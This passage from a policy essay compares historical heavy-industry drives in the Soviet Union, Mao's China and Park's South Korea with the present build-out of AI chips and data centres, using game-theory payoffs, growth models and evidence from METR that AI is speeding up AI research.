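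Catching up in chipmaking takes much longer than catching up in AI models, because a fab takes years to build and learning to run it well can take even longer. Chips in a data centre lose much of their value within a few years, so the argument for acting early is stronger for fabs and toolmakers than for filling data centres with today's chips. Similarly, the tanks the Soviet Union built in the 1930s were mostly useless by 1942, but its ability to make tanks was still useful.

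### What civilian data centres can and cannot do

Pham argues that companies will not build enough computing power on their own. Connecting a large data centre to the grid can take up to seven years in some places, and worldwide data-centre investment for AI may have to reach $5.2 trillion by 2030. Companies also earn nothing from deterring their country's enemies, so they have no commercial reason to pay for it. He proposes the War Production Board as one model for a partnership between government and industry.

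The part of that model he emphasises, public finance and guaranteed orders, holds up better against Landon-Lane and Rockoff's criticism than wartime control of materials does. But American companies are already buying chips in enormous numbers. In the CSIS projection, AI developers and the largest cloud companies hold 13.3 million of the country's 14.3 million AI chips. Slow permits and grid connections are obstacles that a government can remove without taking chips from anyone, and Pham mainly asks for measures of this kind. Investors could lose interest in AI, which would slow the growth of computing capacity, but most of the existing data centres would remain.

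Civilian data centres are also easier to convert to military use than car factories. A carmaker needed new tools before it could make tanks, while a data centre can switch from answering customers' questions to analysing satellite pictures by loading different software. This could take hours for unclassified work. Secret work needs approved buildings, staff with security clearance and networks cut off from the public internet, so preparing an ordinary data centre for it would probably take months. The Pentagon avoids some of this delay by arranging capacity in advance. In December 2022 it chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion, which include secret work.

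Civilian data centres cannot meet some military needs. Satellites and nuclear missiles require chips hardened against radiation, which are usually many years behind commercial ones. The main processor in NASA's Perseverance Mars rover, for example, runs at no more than 200 megahertz, a small fraction of a phone's speed. In 2019 the Pentagon agreed to give SkyWater up to $170 million, largely to make hardened chips with a process that leading manufacturers had introduced more than a decade earlier. A drone also needs its own chip, because it cannot reach a data centre when its radio link is jammed.

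Data centres are large, fixed and easy to find from space. In a war they would be as exposed as the Soviet factories near the frontier, and harder to evacuate, since trucks can carry away the chips but not the power supply. A government worried about war might get more from protected sites, spare power and hardened chips than from another million ordinary chips. These needs justify targeted spending, but they only weakly support giving all computing power priority over other uses.

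### Why two states might both build

Even if both governments would prefer restraint, each may build because it fears the other will. Suppose two states, A and B, each decide whether to launch a large military computing programme. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

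If B holds back, A gets 4 by building and 3 by holding back. If B builds, A gets 2 by building and 1 by holding back. Whatever B does, A does better by building, and the same is true for B. So both build and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The example assumes that both sides can hold back. That probably wasn't true for the Soviet Union after Hitler began to rearm Germany. If B is certain to build, A can only choose between 1 and 2, and the case for building is simple.

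These payoffs assume that each state starts with 3, that building costs 1, and that a military lead adds 2 to the leader's payoff and subtracts 2 from the other state's. If civilian investment already gives both states three-quarters of the capability they want, a state programme can create only a quarter of the lead, worth 0.5 instead of 2. The outcome then depends on the programme's cost.

| | Both hold back | Only one builds (builder, other) | Both build | Outcome |
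|---|---|---|---|---|
| No civilian capability | 3, 3 | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | Both build |
| Civilian capability, programme costs 1 | 3, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 | 2, 2 | Neither builds |
| Civilian capability, programme costs 0.25 | 3, 3 | 3.25, 2.5 | 2.75, 2.75 | Both build |

A general priority for computing power resembles the second row, because the state pays heavily for a small addition to what companies already supply. Hardened chips and secure sites are closer to the third row. Both states still buy them, but each loses only 0.25 compared with mutual restraint, rather than losing 1.

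Real countries differ in civilian capability. China, with a third as many chips as the United States, may see American commercial data centres as a military lead in themselves, especially if the Pentagon has a claim on them in an emergency. Private American investment would then give the American government less reason to build computing power and the Chinese government more.

Verification can also change the result, but only if a state can respond to what it sees. Suppose both states start by holding back, choose again every year with no known end to the rivalry, and build if they catch the other building. A state that cheats gains 1 a year until its rival responds, then loses 1 a year compared with continued restraint. If detection and response take two years, cheating gains 2 in those years and loses 8 over the next eight. Restraint is then the better choice for both, unless a two-year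 lead becomes permanent. If it does, the cheat keeps receiving 4 every year, and even quick detection may come too late. The value of verification therefore depends on the third premise, that a country that falls behind cannot catch up.

CSIS warns that China could hide large clusters of chips at aluminium smelters or near hydroelectric dams, where heavy electricity use would not look suspicious, and that the United States might learn of major Chinese advances only one or two years after they happen. It also suggests that China may have deliberately understated its target of 300 exaflops for 2025, but changes in how officials counted would explain the later overshoot just as well. Satellite estimates help but are imprecise, as Epoch AI's wide range for Huawei's campus at Horinger shows.

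The superpowers' first agreement on offensive nuclear arms, in 1972, limited missile launchers, which satellites could count. Both sides then put more warheads on each missile. A limit on AI chips could likewise push governments towards better software, which satellites can't see. It would also be harder to accept than a limit on missiles, which took almost nothing from civilians. A cap on computing power strict enough to reassure a rival would take chips from hospitals, universities and ordinary companies too.

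## Which of the historical dynamics carry over to AI hardware?

The harmful dynamics of the Soviet and Chinese industrial drives each depended on particular conditions, so the comparison with AI is useful only where those conditions still exist. Most of the conditions are weak or absent in China and the United States today, though China's local governments reproduce some of them on a small scale. Both states may also find it hard to stop the AI hardware programs they have started.

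### Taking from people who cannot refuse

The dynamic that led to famine under Mao almost certainly does not carry over to AI hardware in China or the United States. Chinese villagers starved in 1960 because the state was the only legal buyer of their grain, they could not leave their communes, and they had very little food to spare. Neither the Chinese nor the American government takes food from anyone to pay for AI chips. China's draft data-centre programme would cost about $42 per person a year, and families who can no longer afford a smartphone because of the memory shortage can still afford food.

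Building AI hardware still involves some compulsion, since people may lose a home or some money without having agreed to it. The authorities demolished villages at Horinger to make room for data centres, and an American household cannot move to another grid when data centres raise its electricity bill. These losses are a good reason to compensate people, but they are not comparable to famine.

### Counting size and ignoring use

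Backyard furnaces multiplied because officials earned credit for tonnes of iron and nobody had to find a buyer. Many Chinese local governments face similar incentives with computing centres, since their superiors judge them by investment and the number of racks. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey describes the same habit outside computing, with Chinese officials chasing patent counts and flooding the registries with low-value filings (Frey (2025), in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*). So this dynamic carries over to local projects. It is unclear how much of China's total capacity it affects, because estimates of use range from about 30 to 71 per cent and Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have to find customers for what they build.

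The United States has no national capacity target, and its officials' promotions don't depend on installing racks. An American company that builds an empty data centre normally pays for it. Inside companies, though, managers can create incentives much like those of 1958. Lee Han Chung made this comparison in a 2026 essay about firms that order their staff to use AI. According to daily.dev's summary, *The AI Great Leap Forward*, Lee likens backyard furnaces to polished-looking AI tools that nobody has tested, and false grain reports to productivity figures with no method behind them. Mao's campaign against sparrows killed birds that ate insects as well as grain, and Lee thinks companies make a similar mistake when they dismiss middle managers and software testers. He also describes employees who are told to write down their expertise for AI agents and sabotage the work because they expect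 to lose their jobs once it is done.

Lee predicts a "famine" of unmaintainable software and lost knowledge, and points to the payments company Klarna, which quietly retreated from replacing Salesforce's software with its own AI. One company's retreat is weak evidence of a general collapse. A firm that mistakes demonstrations for products also loses customers to competitors, which a commune did not have. The essay is about using AI rather than building hardware, but if managers are ordering staff to use AI whether or not it helps, some of the demand that justifies new data centres may not last.

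### Reporting what superiors want to hear

In Guangshan county, officials exaggerated the harvest, and the state then took grain based on the exaggerated figure. Both steps were necessary for the disaster. The first is still easy to imagine in China, where impressive numbers may win officials promotion. New construction may not fully explain the jump in the national count of exaflops.

The Daily Economy's *China's AI Hype Echoes Mao's 'Satellite' Era* compares Chinese claims about AI to the impossible production claims of the Great Leap. Making such a claim was called "launching a satellite", a practice the author heard about from a grandfather who had led a production team in a northern village. The author cites a count of 4,311 "leading" AI enterprises and suspects that most of them do not develop AI, much as some solar-panel makers of the early 2000s were shoe manufacturers that switched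 when subsidies became available.

The evidence is mostly anecdotal, and an inflated list of companies is much less serious than an inflated harvest. Outsiders can also download and test DeepSeek's models, whereas they could not check the rice yields reported from Guangdong. The solar industry fits the precedent poorly too, because whatever money it wasted, it produced cheap panels that work.

The second step, taking something from people based on the false figure, does not happen in peacetime because Beijing does not collect a share of each city's reported exaflops. It could happen in a crisis. Suppose the army planned to requisition a quarter of the official 2,185 exaflops, or about 546. If the real capacity were a third lower, the army would be taking 37 per cent of it, and hospitals and companies would lose more than the planners intended. Some exaggeration in China is therefore likely,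 but harm on the scale of 1960 is very unlikely.

In the United States, listed companies publish audited accounts and can face prosecution for deceiving investors, so the government's problem is more often secrecy than false reporting. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) notes that the company redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions but not most of the reasons for them. A government that relied on public documents would know less about the most advanced American AI than the company's staff do, even if nobody had lied to it.

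### Losing what civilians would have learned

Soviet electronics fell behind partly because the armed forces took the best people and supplies and there were too few ordinary customers to learn from. Civilian customers now dominate in both the United States and China, and the Soviet dynamic does not seem to carry over to the United States at present. In China, state direction may have the opposite effect on chips, because data centres that are forced to buy Huawei's chips discover their faults, which helps chipmakers learn. But it may also do some harm to Chinese models, because developers spend time adapting their software to weaker chips.

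Frey worries about a civilian version of the problem. He contrasts Zelenograd with Silicon Valley, where many independent firms could try different ideas, and credits American antitrust policy with opening up the computer industry by unbundling IBM's products and breaking up AT&T. He thinks China and the United States are now both concentrating control. In China, licences and credit go to politically reliable conglomerates, although firms without strong connections, such as DeepSeek, tend to be the most innovative. In the United States, Nvidia supplies about 92 per cent of the specialised chips used for training, and non-compete clauses keep skilled workers from taking their knowledge to new firms.

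Frey's concern about access is reasonable, since a small laboratory cannot learn from experiments it lacks the chips to run. His evidence that scale brings few breakthroughs is now weaker. It relies partly on large models that scored about 5 per cent on a reasoning test, and METR has since found that progress was speeding up at one of the biggest and best-funded developers.

### Budgets without limits

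A soft budget constraint needs someone who might cover a company's losses, but the chance of a rescue does not have to be high. Suppose a computing centre costs 100 million yuan and has a 60 per cent chance of earning 140 million and a 40 per cent chance of earning only 30 million. On average it loses 4 million, so a company spending its own money should not build it. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the city will cover any loss, the company can expect to gain 10 million and the city to lose 14 million. With only a one-in-seven chance of rescue, the company would still break even on average.

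Guo and Xu argue that China is repeating the Soviet experience. They say that heavy government borrowing for AI and chips has added to existing debts and to "chronic soft budget constraints", as the arms race did in the Soviet Union. They also say that China's economy suffers from weak demand, excess capacity and falling prices. They argue that automation by AI will not solve these problems because they are rooted in the country's institutions.

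The soft-budget dynamic probably carries over to local governments and state firms in China, in a milder form than the Soviet one. Their argument fits the indebted investment companies that cities set up much better than it fits Alibaba or Tencent, and the state did let the chipmaker HSMC fail. Part of their case on demand is out of date, because AI use in China almost quadrupled in the first half of 2026. Their broader claim that industrial revolutions need democratic capitalism is hard to reconcile with imperial Germany, which led the world in chemicals under an emperor who appointed its governments.

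American cloud companies have so far faced hard budget constraints, because their shareholders and lenders bear the losses. The government's stake in Intel makes a rescue of that company more likely. These constraints would be tested if a large AI company ran out of money and argued that its failure would hand the lead in AI to China, and it is hard to predict how Washington would respond.

### When too many people depend on the programme

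A programme becomes hard to end when careers and firms depend on it and its critics are punished. Mao was able to resume the Great Leap in 1959 because few colleagues dared to criticise it after Peng Dehuai lost his post for doing so. Soviet planners kept favouring producer goods long after they had officially decided to stop.

Local governments in China kept building computing centres even after Xi Jinping questioned the rush. Officials who have borrowed for a half-finished centre have good reason to finish it. Open criticism of the waste should make correction easier than in 1959, but so far it has not stopped construction.

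In the United States, the pressure comes from companies as much as from officials. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argues that talk of an arms race makes restraining those companies look unpatriotic, like obstructing the Manhattan Project. Frey adds that established firms lobby for rules that protect them from new competitors. But the companies do not always benefit from talk of national security, which also produced the export rule of November 2026 that restricts a profitable business.

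Private investment can also stop suddenly. If investors decide that AI will not be profitable, cloud companies will cut their orders whether or not the government approves. Subsidies, tax credits and purchasing quotas have no such check. Difficulty in stopping is the dynamic most likely to carry over to both countries, at least for the parts of the AI build-out that governments pay for. It is also the hardest to test in advance, because neither government has yet tried to end its programme.

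### Adding depreciation to the growth model

In the version of Feldman's model described earlier, machines lasted for ever. Suppose instead that a fraction d of all capital goes out of use each year. The producer-goods sector then grows at the rate

g/v − d

where g is the share of new equipment that the sector keeps and v is the capital needed for one unit of yearly output. With v = 3, the sector shrinks unless g is greater than 3d. If d is 5 per cent, planners must put more than 15 per cent of new equipment back into the sector to make it grow. If d is 20 per cent, they must put back more than 60 per cent.

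In the earlier example, in which planners reinvest half, depreciation multiplies each consumption figure by e^(−dt), where t is the number of years from the start.

| Years from the start | Consumption if d = 0 | Consumption if d = 5% | Consumption if d = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 5 | 103 | 80 | 38 |
| 10 | 133 | 81 | 18 |
| 15 | 202 | 95 | 10 |
| 20 | 360 | 133 | 7 |

With 5 per cent depreciation, household consumption does not return to 90 until almost the fourteenth year. With 20 per cent it never does, because half of the new equipment is not enough to maintain the producer-goods sector. The example overstates the problem, since a country that relied on such short-lived machines would devote more than a tenth of its output to making them, and a real economy also has houses and power stations, which last much longer than chips. Still, the promise of more consumption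 later depends heavily on capital that lasts, as steelworks and machine tools do.

How quickly an AI chip depreciates depends partly on what its owner uses it for. At 20 per cent a year, a stock of chips would lose half its value in about three and a half years, mostly because newer chips do more work for the same electricity. A hospital that uses a chip to read scans loses little when a better one appears, as long as the old one still works. But a government that wants to match a rival's computing power loses a great deal, because the rival is buying the better chips.

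Feldman's loop also needs machines that make machines. The closest match in AI hardware is the loop between toolmakers and fabs, because lithography machines equip the fabs and some of the fabs' chips go into new lithography machines. A country that lacks both, such as China, could sensibly accept some years of high investment to build them.

AI chips do not make more chips, so they are outside the loop in which heavy industry produces the equipment for its own expansion. Suppose a government buys a million AI chips a year and a fifth of its stock goes out of use annually. The stock would level off near five million, after which new purchases would only replace old chips. Households that gave up consumption to build the stock would have to keep doing so to maintain it. The main exception would be if AI greatly sped up chip production or research.

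### Does AI speed up AI research?

METR's assessment is the best public evidence on this exception. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how a team equal to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on test scores, training, staff numbers and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a pace near 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised it.

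The published estimate uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. On this index, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. If METR includes models from all developers, the figure drops to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

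METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power did not explain the change. He cautions that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

AI would have to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two to double overall progress. The METR researcher Ajeya Cotra, who did not take part in the assessment, calculates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Progress comes from better methods and from more computing power for training. If each had contributed half of it, methods would have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power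 for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power stays the same, researchers' output must rise by the square of three, or nine times. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's very uncertain estimate is a factor of about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of twelve.

Karthik Tadepalli disputes the share that METR credits to AI. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), he argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also give them more chips for experiments. He uses a model in which

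research progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

In this model, doubling progress with the same number of chips would take about 3.5 times as much labour. If labour and chips rise together, each only has to double. After allowing for extra research chips, Tadepalli estimates that AI's share of the acceleration is below 50 per cent. His estimate assumes that Anthropic increased its research computing power in this way.

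The dispute matters less for the comparison with heavy industry than it seems, because on either estimate, chips used for research help to produce more capable AI. They run both the AI that helps researchers and the researchers' experiments. This makes them partly producer goods in Feldman's sense, and the modern equivalent of his g is the share of computing power that goes into improving AI instead of serving customers. Companies already choose this share themselves. A government that ordered them to raise it would be taking services from users now in the hope of better ones later, which is very close to the choice Soviet planners faced.

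But the feedback improves what each chip can do. METR's assessment does not show that AI is producing more chips, or that anyone can build a fab in less than the usual three to five years. The benefits also spread more easily than those of a steelworks. A rival had to capture Soviet machine tools to use them, but Chinese companies have repeatedly matched American models within months. A state that imposed the sacrifice might therefore have to share the benefits with its rivals.

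The condition for a research loop therefore probably holds at one leading company. There is little evidence yet of a loop in chip production, and no comparable outside assessment shows how strong the research effect is in China. This may change quickly, since METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Cotra calculates that if the speed-up compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reaches a similar conclusion in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), though he acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong, bottlenecks could appear or the companies could choose to stop. If these extrapolations are right, a growth model built for steel would be a poor guide to what follows.

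### Shared machines, prices and idle labour

A data centre can switch from civilian to military work much faster than a factory can, so a government has less reason to deprive civilians of computing power in peacetime to be ready for war. But in a crisis, it could take that capacity from them almost overnight.

Prices are another safeguard. Mao's government had closed the grain markets, so a shortage could kill people for months before leaders in Beijing responded. The memory shortage of 2025 soon raised phone prices, and it gives memory manufacturers a reason to expand. Prices are less informative where governments interfere most. When a Chinese data centre must buy Huawei chips, its purchases do not show how much more it would pay for Nvidia's. Trade is also a weaker safeguard where governments restrict it. China can import food and nearly any consumer good it runs short of, but American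 export controls cover the chips its AI companies most want.

Soviet industrialisation also drew on a large reserve of underemployed villagers. China today has people looking for jobs too. The Daily Economy cites a forecast of 12.22 million university graduates entering the labour market in 2025, after a year already known as the toughest on record. But a data centre needs few staff once it is running, and a new graduate cannot step in to operate a lithography machine. The engineers and electricians who build fabs and power lines mostly have jobs already, so moving them to AI projects takes them away from other work.

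AI may be the nearest equivalent to those villagers. If Cotra is roughly right that researchers at Anthropic now get ten times as much done, the company has gained a large supply of labour without having to hire it. Unlike the villagers, though, AI can't work without scarce chips.

### Would South Korea be a better comparison?

Stalin's and Mao's heavy-industry drives are famous partly because they were catastrophic. South Korea also pushed heavy industry for military reasons, with very different results. In 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would stop giving its Asian allies direct military support. South Korea had no arms industry, and North Korea had been building one for years. *Manufacturing Revolutions* (Lane, 2025) describes how President Park Chung-hee responded in January 1973 with a drive to expand steel, other metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and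 petrochemicals. South Korea's early attempts to make weapons had failed because the materials were not good enough.

Foreign lenders were sceptical, and the World Bank had helped to block a steel mill in 1969 because it thought Korea had no comparative advantage in steel. Park's government supported its chosen industries mainly with cheap credit. Subsidised loans made up half of all domestic lending and carried interest rates about five percentage points lower than ordinary loans. Companies in these industries also received tax breaks and could import machinery and materials with little or no duty. The incentives were generous, but private firms still ran most of the factories.

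Lane compared the chosen industries with other Korean manufacturers, whose output had followed a similar path before 1973. The table shows how much more the chosen industries changed.

| Outcome | Average effect relative to other industries |
|---|---|
| Output | +128% |
| Investment | +81.4% |
| Employment | +63.8% |
| Output per worker | +17.2% |
| Prices | −9.6% |
| Chance of a comparative advantage in exports | +10.6 percentage points |

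An industry has a comparative advantage here if it makes up a larger share of Korea's exports than of the world's. The change took time and became clearest after the drive ended. Companies that bought the new industries' products also expanded. Investment elsewhere kept rising, and Lane found no sign that the drive crowded it out, in sharp contrast to the Soviet consumer-goods industries. However, his estimate for investment in the chosen industries is much less certain when he uses broader industry categories.

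These figures compare industries with one another, so they do not show whether Korean households gained from the drive overall, once the cost of the cheap loans is counted. Lane notes that one earlier study argued the drive had harmed Korea's exports compared with those of similar countries, and that studies of industrial policy in Japan found little benefit. He also acknowledges that industrial policy has often failed.

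Korea's success is often attributed to exports. The government wanted heavy industry to supply half of all exports by 1980, and the sector passed that share by 1983. A foreign shipping company could refuse a bad Korean ship, whereas a Soviet factory often had to accept whatever its supplier sent. Foreign sales therefore put pressure on firms to perform and gave officials a measure of success that local managers could not easily inflate. Lane's estimates are consistent with this explanation but don't test it directly, because his study measures the combined effect of all the policies.

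Korea also shows how hard it can be to stop an industrial drive. Its drive ended after six years because an assassin killed Park in 1979. Park's successors then withdrew the special loan rates and began to free the banks from state control. If Park had lived, the programme might have lasted much longer, and its results might look worse.

In several ways, China's present policy looks more like Park's than like Mao's. It combines a security motive and state credit with private companies that sell to paying customers. But Park's planners were following Japan, so they could see which industries were likely to work and what good steel should cost. AI companies have no finished example to copy. Foreign buyers also haven't tested Chinese AI chips as they tested Korean ships. Huawei has put off selling its newest AI chips abroad, and many of its customers at home cannot buy Nvidia's, so its sales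 show little about whether customers with a choice would buy its chips.
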